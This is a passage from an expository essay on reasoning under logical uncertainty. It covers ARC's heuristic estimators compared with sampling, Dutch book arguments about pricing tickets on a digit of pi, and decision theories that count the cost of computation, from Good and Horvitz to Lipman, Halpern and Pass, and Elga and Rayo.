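The advice serves as the reason for the coincidence. It can fall short of a proof, because the program may also accept some circuits that are not special. Refuting the conjecture would also prove that P differs from NP, because if P equals NP, a fast program can check directly whether a circuit is special. De Bona (2025) showed in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself under one further assumption.

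### Estimators compared with sampling

The usual way to estimate an average is to try random cases. Sampling requires no understanding of the problem, so it is a clear standard for heuristic arguments to meet. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) propose a "matching sampling principle". According to this principle, for any kind of calculation there is an estimator that, given a short explanation of the particular case, is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing. They require the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the calculation, so that it can't simply state the answer.

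They also require the estimator to be "mechanistic", which they do not define formally. Roughly, its estimates may not rest on the assumption that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives an example. Each whole number up to 2^30 has the value 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and their values add up to 60. Sampling gives an estimate of 60/1,000, or 0.06. A mechanistic estimator uses the default presumption that the values behave like independent coin tosses, so it counts the unchecked numbers as averaging 0 and gives 60/2^30, or about 0.00000006.

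The true average is very close to 0, so the second answer is far better. If the values behaved like coin tosses, their total would also grow barely faster than the square root of the number of values. That prediction is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

The most thorough comparison with sampling so far concerns neural networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use the weights of a particular network to estimate its average output over random inputs. The network passes a list of n numbers through several layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of weights and then, in most of the experiments, replaces negative results with 0. Their estimator, a form of cumulant propagation, starts with the known distribution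 of the inputs and calculates approximate cumulants for each layer from those of the layer before, without running any input through the network.

They prove that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough required error, the estimator needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to n. The proof covers networks whose layers apply polynomials, and they expect it to extend to other networks. In the experiments, the lists had up to 256 numbers, and they computed the true averages from about 17 billion samples per network. The table shows the results for the best versions of the estimator at n = 256.

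| Hidden layers | Result against sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations |
|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Starts to do worse than sampling once it tracks fourth-order cumulants |

The advantage was largest for rare events. In one test, the estimator estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, its typical error was below 30 percent. A sample of 5,695 would usually contain no such event, and sampling does worse there than guessing zero.

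These figures count arithmetic operations, and the current program spends most of its running time on other steps. The guarantees also apply only to networks with random weights. When Wu and colleagues used the estimator to train a small network to imitate another, it worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because a partly trained network's weights are no longer random. It is still an open question whether the method can match sampling in very deep networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimators of random networks.

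Cumulant propagation is very accurate on these random networks, even though it can violate the third condition. For this class of problems, at least, an estimator can be accurate without meeting every coherence condition. The networks are also a favourable case, because they have little hidden structure that a presumption of independence would miss.

### Whether such an estimator exists, and whether its estimates are credences

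Trained networks have such structure, but an estimator would need someone to point it out. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Even if a good explanation always exists, it may be impossible to find. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no fast method can extract anything from its text beyond the program's output on each input. The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid this problem by recording structure during training, before it is hidden in the finished weights.

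Some estimates do look like credences. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns data into strings of 256 bits. Whether any 256-bit input gives an output of 256 zeros is a fixed mathematical fact, but nobody can work it out by trying every input. There are 2^256 such inputs, and if each independently has a probability of 2^−256 of giving all zeros, the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent. So $0.63 seems a reasonable price for a ticket that pays $1 if such an input exists.

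Other estimates would make bad betting prices. Before anyone noticed the formula for cubes, the estimator would have given probability 1 to a false statement, and someone who took this as a credence should have been willing to bet on the statement at any odds. Christiano and colleagues say that their probabilities leave out the risk of an overlooked relationship. Cumulant propagation can also give "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

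A mechanistic estimator also ignores evidence that would persuade most people. Suppose a heuristic argument suggests that a program outputs 0 on average, but 100 random inputs all give 1. According to Neyman and colleagues, the estimator should return 100 divided by the total number of inputs, which may be close to 0. Someone betting on the next output would be foolish to rely on that estimate. The 2022 paper likewise concedes that if twin primes suddenly stopped appearing, a sensible person would stop betting on the heuristic rate long before finding out why.

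Christiano and colleagues reply that they want to formalize only the part of reasoning that works forward from the definition of a quantity. A person would still have to combine the result with observed cases and the track record of similar arguments. A logical inductor could in principle learn from that record how far to trust a given kind of heuristic argument, but it would need the outcomes of a great many such arguments.

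## Whether a sure loss counts against someone who could not see it

Suppose ten tickets cover the possible values of the millionth digit of pi, and the ticket on the correct value pays $1. A reasoner who has not calculated the digit will buy or sell any of them at 12 cents. Anyone can sell the reasoner all ten for $1.20, pay out $1 on the winning ticket and keep 20 cents. At 10 cents each, the full set costs $1, and an opponent who trades all ten gains nothing. But the digit is 1, and someone who has calculated it can buy the ticket on 1 from the reasoner for 10 cents and collect $1.

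Both sets of prices violate the probability axioms. Most people would say that a reasoner with the 12-cent prices has made a mistake, while one with the 10-cent prices has met someone who knew more. Whether they are right depends on what a sure loss is supposed to prove.

### One payoff at two prices

The amount a reasoner loses shows little about the quality of its opinions. Suppose the rules force the reasoner to trade up to one ticket of each kind with an opponent who knows the digit is 1. If the reasoner prices every ticket at 10 cents, the opponent gains 90 cents by buying the ticket on 1 and another 90 cents by selling the other nine, or $1.80 in total. If the reasoner prices every ticket at zero, the opponent gains only $1. Yet those prices are absurd as opinions, and anyone could take all ten tickets for nothing. Skyrms makes the general point in *Coherence* that bookmakers who know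 which customers to expect may do best to post odds that are far from their own beliefs, and sometimes incoherent.

Skyrms therefore follows Ramsey in treating the cunning bettor as a "dramatic device". The possible loss is a symptom of the underlying fault, which is valuing the same payoffs at two different prices. In Skyrms's example, a bookmaker values two contracts at one ounce of gold each. One pays a pound of gold if the horse Stewball wins, and the other pays the same if Molly wins. The bookmaker values a contract on "Stewball or Molly" at four ounces, although it pays exactly what the two separate contracts, valued at two ounces in total, pay together. The 12-cent prices have the same fault, because the ten tickets together are worth a dollar and the reasoner values them at $1.20.

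It is harder to say whether a reasoner who prices each ticket at 10 cents is valuing the same arrangement differently under two descriptions. Skyrms defines a betting arrangement by its payoff in each possible state of affairs. If the states are the mathematically possible ones, the ticket on 1 pays a dollar in all of them, so it is the same arrangement as a dollar bill, and the reasoner values it at 10 cents. But Skyrms says people should recognize one arrangement under two descriptions because their sameness is "an immediate consequence of the underlying truth functional logic". A truth table shows that the ten tickets add up to a dollar, given that exactly one value is right, but it does not show that the digit is 1, so this reason does not apply to the ticket on 1.

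Howson (1993), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, argues that the fault lies in what people believe about their prices. To call a price fair is to believe that it gives neither side an advantage. If a set of prices guarantees a loss, they cannot all be fair, so anyone who thinks they are has made an error. This works well for the 12-cent prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty that someone may be 50 percent confident of a claim while knowing that it is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, and so knowing that 50 cents is not a fair price for it. Similarly, the reasoner with 10-cent prices already knows that all ten are wrong, since one ticket is worth a dollar and the other nine are worth nothing, so they don't have the mistaken belief that Howson describes. Howson also says that a fair price depends on the information a person has, but then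 it matters whether that information includes everything that follows from it.

David Christensen, who defends logical omniscience as an ideal, tries to remove betting from the argument. As Hájek reports, Christensen finds it implausible that being more confident in P than in "P or Q" is fundamentally a flaw in someone's preferences. He holds that credences "sanction" certain bets as fair. If the credences of a simple agent, who cares only about money and values every dollar equally, sanction bets that logic guarantees will lose, he considers those credences defective in that agent and in anyone else who has them. This argument applies to the 10-cent prices whether or not the agent can see the guaranteed loss.

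The best reason to agree with Christensen about the 10-cent prices is that consistency does not depend on what anybody knows. Gottlob Frege's axioms for arithmetic were inconsistent for years before Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about credences, and concludes that if a Dutch book reveals an inconsistency, it does not matter that the bookmaker needed logical knowledge the bettor lacked. But few people would call Frege irrational for accepting his axioms. The 10-cent prices can likewise be inconsistent without showing that the reasoner reasoned badly.

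### Knowledge and computing power

The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock has argued that how much a Dutch book counts against someone depends on what the bookmaker has to know. A bookmaker can exploit the 12-cent prices by knowing only the prices, but must also know the digit to be sure of exploiting the 10-cent prices.

Hájek draws a related distinction between losing to someone who knows the outcome and losing "come what may". A bookmaker who knows how a race will end can take a bettor's money, but the bettor would have won if the race had gone differently. A bettor loses "come what may" only if the fault lies in the credences themselves and the bettor could in principle detect it by reasoning alone. This distinguishes a loss to a bookmaker with inside knowledge from a loss caused by failing to add up prices, but it doesn't distinguish the two sets of ticket prices, because the digit could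 not have been different and reasoning alone would reveal it.

Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, imagines a bookmaker who sees a spreadsheet of a person's credences and understands words such as "not" and "all", but not the other words. For all this bookmaker knows, "whales" could mean fish. If the person has a credence of 0.6 in "All whales are mammals" and 0.5 in its negation, the bookmaker can sell them a £1 bet on each for a total of £1.10 and will pay out only £1, whatever "whales" means. Mahtani counts credences as incoherent only if some set of bets would lose the person money under every interpretation of the words the bookmaker doesn't understand.

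Such a bookmaker can still beat the 10-cent prices. Suppose the spreadsheet shows that the reasoner is certain of the axioms of arithmetic needed to calculate the digit. The bookmaker can derive "the digit is 1" from those axioms by logic, without knowing what they are about. The bookmaker then buys the ticket on 1 for 10 cents and takes a free ticket that pays a dollar if any of the axioms is false. If the words mean something that makes the axioms true, the ticket on 1 pays. Otherwise the free ticket pays. The bookmaker gains at least 90 cents, using only information the reasoner had at the start and enough time to calculate.

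People who excuse the 10-cent prices therefore have to excuse a lack of computing power as well as a lack of information. They can start from sure losses that nearly everyone excuses. Hájek points out that a bet against water being H₂O must lose, because water is H₂O in every possible world, but it was once quite reasonable to doubt this. Pettigrew's example is someone who has never heard that the American activist Stokely Carmichael took the name Kwame Ture, and so might bet that they were two people. That bet loses in every possible world, but the bettor has done nothing irrational, so Pettigrew counts only the worlds that the person has not ruled out.

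A defender of the axioms can answer that thinking is enough to discover the digit but not the change of name. This difference is real, but it doesn't help someone who has to name a price in the next minute and can't discover either fact in that time.

Ellery Eells's complaint about Hacking applies here. If neither side has noticed that ten times 12 is 120, the 12-cent prices seem faultless as well. One can avoid this by asking how much work it takes to find the loss rather than who has noticed it. Adding ten prices takes a few seconds. Calculating the millionth digit of pi by hand would take more than a lifetime, though a modern computer can do it in seconds. The 10-cent prices may therefore be reasonable for someone with a pencil but careless for someone at a computer with a lot of money at stake.

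The argument also assumes that somebody will eventually settle the bets. If the digit is so remote that nobody may ever calculate it, an opponent who buys all ten tickets at 8 cents each may never collect the dollar, though selling all ten at 12 cents each is still safe. As *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* points out, the threat of a sure loss then rules out prices that total more than a dollar, but not prices that total less.

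Mahtani draws a much more sceptical conclusion in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*. A "guaranteed" loss might be a loss in every possible world, in every world where the person has these credences, or under every interpretation of the words, and philosophers also disagree about which worlds are possible. Mahtani finds problems with combining these readings, with accepting all of them and with choosing one, and concludes that the theorems cannot justify any principle of rationality. The ticket example supports a milder conclusion. For someone who is certain that exactly one value is right, the 12-cent prices guarantee a loss on all the main readings. Whether the 10-cent prices do depends on the reading, so the ambiguity weakens the argument for logical omniscience more than the argument that ten prices must add up to a dollar.

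### Losses over time

The reasoner with 10-cent prices may plan to calculate the digit by evening. The price of the ticket on 1 will then rise to a dollar, and an opponent who foresaw this could buy the ticket in the morning and sell it back at night for a 90-cent profit. Mahtani shows that this proves nothing against the reasoner, because anyone who changes their mind would lose money to a bookmaker who knew about the change in advance. For example, someone whose credence that rain will cancel a cricket match rises from 1/2 in the morning to 3/4 at lunchtime would lose 25p. Mahtani therefore lets the bookmaker see only a person's current credences. Under that rule nobody can be sure of profiting from the plan to calculate, because the average later price of each ticket is still 10 cents.

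Other plans do allow a sure profit, as the faulty plan for finding prime factors did. Suppose the first stage of the calculation shows only whether the digit is odd or even. If it is even, the reasoner plans to price the five even digits at 20 cents each. If it is odd, the reasoner plans to price 7 at 60 cents and the other four odd digits at 10 cents each. The prices add up to a dollar at every stage, but the plan loses 20 cents.

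| The reasoner's trades | Digit is even | Digit is odd |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the ticket on 7 for 10 cents, and buys it back for 60 if the digit is odd | gains 10 cents | loses 50 cents |
| Sells, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays 60 cents if the digit is even | loses 30 cents | gains 30 cents |
| Both together | loses 20 cents | loses 20 cents |

The fault is again in the average later price, which for the ticket on 7 is 30 cents instead of 10.

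Skyrms interprets this kind of loss in the same way as the others. The reasoner's present prices imply that a bet on 7, cancelled if the digit is even, should cost 10/50 of a dollar, or 20 cents, but the plan commits the reasoner to a price of 60 cents for the same bet. Howson rejects this reading, arguing that a person who believes something today and its negation tomorrow has changed their mind, not contradicted themselves. The same is true of someone who thinks one price fair today and another fair tomorrow.

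In Howson's example, someone is certain of a claim today but has reason to fear that a brain lesion will make them doubt it tomorrow. Ordinary forgetting can have the same effect. A reasoner who has just calculated that the digit of pi is 1 values the ticket on 1 at a dollar, but may know that in a year they will have forgotten the result and will price the ticket at 10 cents again. An opponent can sell them the ticket today and buy it back next year, for a sure profit of 90 cents. The reasoner can foresee this loss, yet it would be silly to become less certain of the digit today. William Talbott used a similar case in 1991, about someone who remembers last night's dinner and knows that the memory will fade.

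So a person can foresee a sure loss without being at fault. Fault depends on whether they regard the later price as the result of good reasoning. Nobody plans to forget as a way of improving their opinions. The plan to favour 7 is different, because the reasoner intends to treat "the digit is odd" as strong evidence for 7, even though it is equally good evidence for 1, 3, 5 and 9. Howson's objection is right about changes that a person merely predicts, but it doesn't apply to a bad rule that they endorse now.

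The standard rule for learning can also produce a sure loss if the results a reasoner might learn overlap, as J. Dimitri Gallow showed in 2019. Suppose the reasoner will prove either that the digit is above 2 or that it is below 7, but not both. Each result leaves seven values. If the reasoner spreads the probability evenly over those seven, the price of a ticket on "3, 4, 5 or 6" will rise from 40 cents to 4/7 of a dollar, or about 57 cents, whichever result they prove. An opponent can buy the ticket now and sell it back later for a sure profit of about 17 cents. The reasoner should also have considered how likely they were to find each result. If they were equally likely to find either one when both were true, the price should have stayed at 40 cents. This matters for mathematics because the lemma someone proves often depends on where they looked.

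Many changes of mind follow no plan. Howson observes that we are not perfect reasoners and keep discovering new consequences of our positions. An opponent can't arrange bets that guarantee a profit from an idea neither side has thought of yet.

### What each proposal protects against

The main proposals for limited reasoners give different answers about the tickets, largely because they assume different opponents.

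| Proposal | May the tickets cost 12 cents each? | May they cost 10 cents each? | The opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full axioms | No | No | Has no extra facts, but unlimited computing power |
| Good's revised axiom | Not once the reasoner has seen that exactly one value is right | Yes, until the reasoner has seen the result | Has seen only the implications the reasoner has seen |
| Hacking and Pettigrew | Not once the reasoner knows that exactly one value is right | Yes, until the reasoner rules out the other nine | Knows only what the reasoner knows |
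| Gaifman's local algebra | Not if the set has a proof that exactly one value is right | Yes, until the set includes the calculation | Uses only proofs in the set |
| Pseudo-distributions | Not if the equations say that exactly one value is right | Yes, until proofs of the chosen degree settle the digit | Uses only proofs up to that degree |
| Rates of incoherence | Yes, at a measured cost | Yes, at a measured cost | Has unlimited computing power |
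| Logical inductors | Yes, for any finite time | Yes | Is a fast program with limited losses |
| Heuristic estimators | Not once someone supplies the argument that exactly one value is right | Yes, until someone supplies the calculation | None, since the estimates need not be betting prices |

Real opponents do not have to keep to these limits. A reasoner who uses the degree-2 prices for the triangle loses 25 cents to anyone who lists the four ways of dividing its corners, which is easier than checking the prices against sums of squares. Limiting the kind of proof an opponent may use can therefore leave the reasoner open to losses that are easy to find by another method. Logical inductors avoid this problem by guarding against every fast program, but only in the long run.

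### What would settle the dispute

Both sides could accept that the 10-cent prices are inconsistent in the way Frege's axioms were and still disagree about whether this is a reason to criticize the reasoner. To show that it is, a defender of the full axioms could try to find prices that the reasoner ought to prefer without doing the calculation, but there don't seem to be any. As with accuracy, nobody can find prices that are sure to improve on 10 cents each without knowing the digit. The defender therefore needs to argue that people can be irrational for missing a standard even when nothing they could do in the time available would bring them closer to it.

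Someone who excuses the 10-cent prices, but not every loss that people fail to notice, has to say which losses a reasoner should have found. Under the most promising test, prices are faulty if an opponent with the same information as the reasoner and no more computing power could find a sure profit. The 12-cent prices fail this test, but the 10-cent prices pass if the reasoner has only a pencil. The test would be convincing if someone could prove that a limited reasoner can always pass it. The results for the MIRI algorithm and MacFie's market are discouraging, because they suggest that a reasoner may need far more computing power than its opponents to guarantee even a limit on its total losses.

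## How the cost of thinking changes utility and choice

A reasoner who can't finish a calculation also violates the axioms that govern preferences. In Savage's theory, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. The bet "win $1 if 2^67 − 1 is prime" pays nothing in every state, because the number is composite in all of them. The theory therefore treats the bet as the same act as "win nothing", and nobody can prefer an act to itself. Yet Mersenne, who believed that the number was prime, would sensibly have preferred the bet to winning nothing.

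Listing the bet as a separate act still leaves a conflict with Savage's axioms, which imply that a rational person never chooses an act that leaves them worse off in every state than another available act would. If Mersenne had paid 50 cents for the bet, he would have been 50 cents worse off in every state than if he had kept his money.

*Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman, 1999) gives a similar example. Someone can take $100 or a closed box, which is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is a 1 and contains $200 otherwise. If the digit is not a 1, the box contains $200 in every state, so it is equivalent to $200 in cash under the theory. But a person who thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the digit is a 1 would expect $180 from the box on average, and a cautious person might reasonably take the $100.

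Savage suspected that a theory that accounted for the effort of thinking would lead to paradox. The theory might contradict itself, since it has to let people value the same payoff at two different amounts. Someone following it might also never reach a decision, since deciding whether to think takes thought. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that assuming logical omniscience also leads to contradictions when an agent's environment can contain a description of the agent.

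### What free information is worth

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility. The walker from the earlier example has credence 0.3 in rain and assigns utility 10 to a dry walk without an umbrella, 0 to a soaking and 8 to a walk with the umbrella. The table shows each utility multiplied by the probability of the weather.

| Plan | Rain (0.3) | No rain (0.7) | Total |
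|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 2.4 | 5.6 | 8 |
| Always leave it | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Find out first, then choose | 2.4 | 7 | 9.4 |

A free and perfectly reliable forecast is therefore worth 1.4 to the walker. In general, write g(e, A) for the probability of a finding e times the expected utility of act A given e. The theorem says that

Σₑ max_A g(e, A) ≥ max_A Σₑ g(e, A)

On the left side, the reasoner picks the best act for each finding, while on the right side the reasoner picks one act for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because someone who has the information can still choose the same act every time. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms gives this short proof and reports that Savage published a version of the theorem in 1954. Frank Ramsey had sketched one in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that he never published.

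Skyrms also spells out the assumptions. Getting the information must not change the options, as it does when the comedian Lou Costello lights his only match to check that it is dry. People must also expect to use the information properly, updating by conditional probability and then choosing the best act.

Under the theorem, calculation has no value for a coherent reasoner, because such a reasoner is already certain of the result. Each sum then has only one term, so the two sides are equal.

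In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) use an example to show how odd this is. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds. Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note nearby. On the standard theory, Watson is already certain of the answer, so even the slight effort of looking at the note is wasted.

### A ten-dollar digit

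Dynamic probabilities can change through thought alone, so calculation has a value. If correctly naming the millionth digit of pi wins $10, a blind guess is worth $1 on average, so calculating the digit is worth up to $9.

Skyrms extends Good's theorem to cases like this, in which a person only thinks. The extension mainly requires that the person's present probabilities equal the average of the ones they expect to have later. Here the best guess is worth $10 times the largest of the ten credences. Thinking may raise different credences in different cases, and the largest credence after thinking is, on average, at least as high as the largest credence now.

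Most of a calculation's value may come at the end. Suppose the first half of the work shows only whether the digit is odd or even. That raises the value of a guess from $1 to $2, and the second half raises it to $10. If each half costs $3, someone who completes a stage only when its immediate gain exceeds its cost will never start, even though the whole calculation costs $6 and adds $9 to the value of the guess.

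Good's type 2 rationality, which counts the cost of thinking, can justify using a rough method. Suppose a slow method always gives the right digit and costs $5, while a quick one costs $2 and is right nine times in ten. If the right digit wins $10, the quick method is worth 9 − 2 = $7 on average and the slow one 10 − 5 = $5, so the quick method is better. If the prize is $100, the quick method is worth $88 and the slow one $95, so the slow method is better.

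These values are dynamic utilities. Like dynamic probabilities, they can change as a person thinks. For example, a chess player may revise their estimate of a queen sacrifice while analyzing it.

The digit example is consistent if the person treats all ten digits as possible, which Hacking's rule allows. But it leaves out the effort of working out what the calculation is worth.

### Horvitz's value of computation

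The computer scientist Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford, turned type 2 rationality into a method for machines. His *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) separates the value of the action a program recommends from the losses incurred in reaching the recommendation, such as those from delay. The net value of more computation is the increase in the action's value minus the increase in these losses. A program's answer may keep getting more precise while its overall value falls, so there is a best time to stop. Horvitz's sketch of a medical emergency also shows that the best method can depend on urgency. A method that improves slowly but eventually gives better answers is best when there is time, one that improves quickly at first is best when there is less, and a stored rule of thumb is best when there is almost none.

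*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applies the idea to a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. Doctors must decide whether to put her on a ventilator. Her heart may stop if her lungs are failing and they wait, but ventilating her needlessly may lead to a long hospital stay and a high risk of pneumonia. The program calculates the probability of respiratory failure from a belief network with 37 variables. It solves up to 144 subproblems and can give upper and lower bounds on the final probability after each one. On a computer of the time, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds. The full calculation would have taken almost half an hour, at about 12 seconds per subproblem.

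Suppose that withholding a needed ventilator does 3 units of harm and using an unneeded one does 1. The doctors should then use it if the probability of failure is above 1/4. After 36 seconds, the bounds on that probability might be 0.10 and 0.60. Horvitz and colleagues treat every value in between as equally likely, so the average is 0.35, and using the ventilator immediately has an expected harm of 0.65. Finishing the calculation instantly would reduce this to 0.56, because the doctors would withhold the ventilator if the probability turned out to be below 1/4. More computation can therefore reduce expected harm by at most 0.09, and the program should stop if the delay would do more harm than that. After 72 seconds, the bounds might be 0.35 and 0.60. Every value in that range is above 1/4, so more computation can't change the decision.

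Horvitz and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the program could deliver much of the value of a complete calculation long before it finished. This is good evidence that the approach is useful, but it doesn't fully answer Savage. The network and the patient's symptoms already determine the final probability, so treating a range of values as possible violates the axioms. Horvitz and colleagues handle uncertainty about the final probability as if it were ordinary uncertainty about facts, but they don't give axioms for it.

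### Deciding how to decide

Horvitz and colleagues also warn that working out the value of computation can take considerable time. Suppose the calculation of the ten-dollar digit is equally likely to cost $2 or $12, and a person can find out which for $1. Starting at once is worth 10 − 7 = $3 on average. Finding out first is worth (8 + 1)/2 − 1 = $3.50, or 50 cents more, because the person can guess blindly if the cost is $12. But if comparing these two options takes more than 50 cents' worth of thought, the person would have done better to start at once. They would need another comparison to know whether it does, and so on without end.

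The simplest reply is to stop somewhere, which is sensible but leaves open where to stop. Horvitz accepts that designers will often have to limit how much a program reasons about its own reasoning. Elga and Rayo agree that at some point a person apparently has to choose without weighing the cost of the process that led to the choice.

A more ambitious reply is to optimize the program instead of each decision. *Bounded optimality*, a page by Horvitz, defines this goal as the highest expected utility a system can achieve over the problems it will face, given its hardware. Suppose a program will answer many ten-dollar questions about digits of pi, and finding the digit at position n costs n/1,000 dollars. Its designer can work out once that the program should calculate digits up to position 9,000 and guess after that. For each question, the program then only compares n with 9,000 instead of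 calculating how long to think.

The designer, however, still has to think, and may not know when to stop looking for a better program. This regress is less harmful for the designer, because one good design can be reused for thousands of questions. Proving that a program is the best possible requires proving how much work the problems need, which often nobody can do. Horvitz therefore also considers the weaker goal of choosing the best from a fixed set of methods. The approach also needs a range of problems, because if the only question is the millionth digit of pi, the best program is one that prints "1".

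A theory of choice can also be used only to judge choices from the outside. On this view, a choice is rational if it has the highest expected utility, whether or not the person worked that out. This avoids a regress because the person doesn't have to calculate anything, but it doesn't tell them how to find the rational choice.

### Lipman's impossible states

To represent Mersenne's preference, we could add a state in which 2^67 − 1 is prime. Lipman sees several difficulties with this approach. Allowing any value for each of the first 10,000 digits of √2 would require at least 100,000 states, and a person would need preferences among all the acts defined on those states. Some states would be bizarre, such as one where multiplication works as usual but 200 × 1 is not 200. People would also need sensible preferences after learning contradictions, such as that envelope a contains $10 more than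 b, b $10 more than c, and c $10 more than a.

Lipman therefore starts from the ordinary states and derives the impossible ones from people's choices. Suppose an envelope contains either $1 or nothing. Mersenne prefers the envelope to 50 cents if he hears that it contains $1 exactly when 2^67 − 1 is prime, but he prefers the 50 cents if he hears that the envelope is empty. The two pieces of information are logically equivalent, but his choices show that he has not recognized this. Lipman adds an impossible state in which one is true and the other false. The original bet is still the same act as "win nothing", and Mersenne's ignorance now shows in how he responds to information.

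Lipman's theorem says when a person's choices fit expected utility over the enlarged set of states. Roughly, one body of information tells a person at least as much as another if it implies the other and adding the other changes none of their preferences. The choices must meet these conditions:

- Given any information, a numerical scale can represent the person's preferences.
- If A tells the person at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then A tells them at least as much as C.
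- A tells the person at least as much as B exactly when it tells them at least as much as each sentence in B.

These conditions are also sufficient when combined with either of two further assumptions. They allow for a person who recognizes every logical equivalence and for one who recognizes none. But Lipman acknowledges that the condition on A, B and C excludes people with a fixed amount of time, who might have time to get from A to B, or from B to C, but not from A to C. The last condition excludes the tourist who walks to a closed museum on a Monday. Reminding the tourist of either the day or the museum's hours doesn't change what they do, but reminding them of both makes them turn back.

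The theorem partly answers Savage by showing that people can miss logical consequences and still have probabilities and utilities without contradiction. Lipman also avoids the regress, because the utilities only describe what people choose and nobody has to calculate them. But the theory starts from people's preferences after they have finished thinking, so it doesn't account for the time and effort that thinking takes. It also leaves out people with limited time, for whom these matter most.

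### Choosing a program

In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) propose a theory in which a person chooses a program. The person's utility depends on the state and on the program's input, output and complexity. Complexity can mean running time, memory, or even how hard it is to find the program. The best program has the highest expected utility.

In one example, a person without a computer must say whether a number is prime. A correct answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and saying "pass" earns $1. If the number seems as likely to be prime as not, guessing wins nothing on average, so passing is better. A method that settles the question is better still if it costs less than $999. But the best choice also depends on the starting probability. About one in 27 numbers below 2^40 is prime, so someone who always answers "not prime" for random numbers in that range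 would win about $925 on average without calculating anything.

The theory also needs impossible states, including some in which a composite number is prime. It needs them even to represent uncertainty about running times, because how long a program takes on a given input is a mathematical fact that a person may not know.

Halpern and Pass use the theory to explain why people pay for hints. Suppose a safe contains a secret number from 1 to 1,000, and its combination is a string of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits of the combination gives no information about the secret, so by the usual measure the hint has no value. But it reduces the number of possible combinations from 2^40 (about a trillion) to 2^20 (about a million). If opening the safe is worth 10 and a person has time to try only 2^20 combinations, the hint raises the expected value of the attempt from about 0.00001 to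 10.

Their account also implies that some apparent biases can be reasonable. Harvard professors who already had a health plan chose new options less often than new professors did. Someone who is fairly happy with their plan can sensibly decide that comparing the alternatives isn't worth the trouble.

Halpern and Pass show that decision theory can include the cost of thinking without contradiction, which Savage doubted. Their result assumes that the person can pick the best program, which may be harder than solving the original problem. A program's cost can include the difficulty of finding it, but the person still has to compare the costs of all the programs. Their theory also allows any probabilities the person gives to impossible states, so it allows a baseless credence of 0.9 that a digit is 7, just as it allows 0.1.

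### Elga and Rayo's fragmented beliefs

Elga and Rayo object to theories that simply allow incoherent credences, because the value of an option may then depend on how it is described. Suppose someone can press a piano key with their left ring finger. "Use the second finger from the left" and "use the fourth finger from the right" both describe this act, but someone with incoherent credences may give the two descriptions different expected utilities, and the theory then needs a rule for which one counts.

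Another approach is to give a person several sets of credences, each coherent and each for a different situation. Someone may know how to spell "dreamt" but be unable to think of a six-letter word ending in "mt" for a crossword. The credences they use when writing an essay reflect the fact that "dreamt" is such a word, but the ones they use when solving the crossword don't. On this approach, the person should maximize expected utility in each situation using the credences for that situation.

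Logical thinking means attending to particular sentences. Moriarty's associate offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about sun and wind is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson doesn't see this at first. Each time he attends to one of its parts, he becomes certain of how "and", "or" and "not" work in that part, and updates his probabilities by conditioning on this. After enough steps he is certain that the sentence is false, so he declines the bet.

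Deciding what to think about is a choice like any other. If Watson starts with a credence of 0.3 in the sentence, the bet is worth 0.3 × 95 − 0.7 × 5 = £25 to him. If he could settle the question first, he would bet only if the sentence were true, and his expected gain would be 0.3 × 95 = £28.50. He should therefore think it over if that costs less than the difference, £3.50.

Elga and Rayo avoid impossible states by using possible worlds in which words have different meanings. Watson's uncertainty is then partly about language. They accept that Frege, whose axioms for arithmetic turned out to be inconsistent, was wrong about mathematics as well as language. On their view, his mistaken belief about mathematics was a matter of how he tended to speak and reason across many situations, and no single set of credences has to contain it.

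Even their limited requirement can be demanding. In an example they credit to Dogramaci, a poker player attends to "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart". The player gives the first a credence of 4/52, the second 13/52, and both being true 1/52. The player must then give exactly 16/52 to "an ace or a heart", although many people would excuse a small error in a quick judgment.

This theory is the closest of these to what Savage wanted. Each set of credences is coherent, so the usual mathematics applies, and the disutility of attending to a sentence counts like that of any other act. The regress remains, and Elga and Rayo say it needs further work. Their rule assesses Watson's choice from outside, since he couldn't weigh whether to attend to a sentence he hasn't yet thought of.

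### When ignorance deserves criticism

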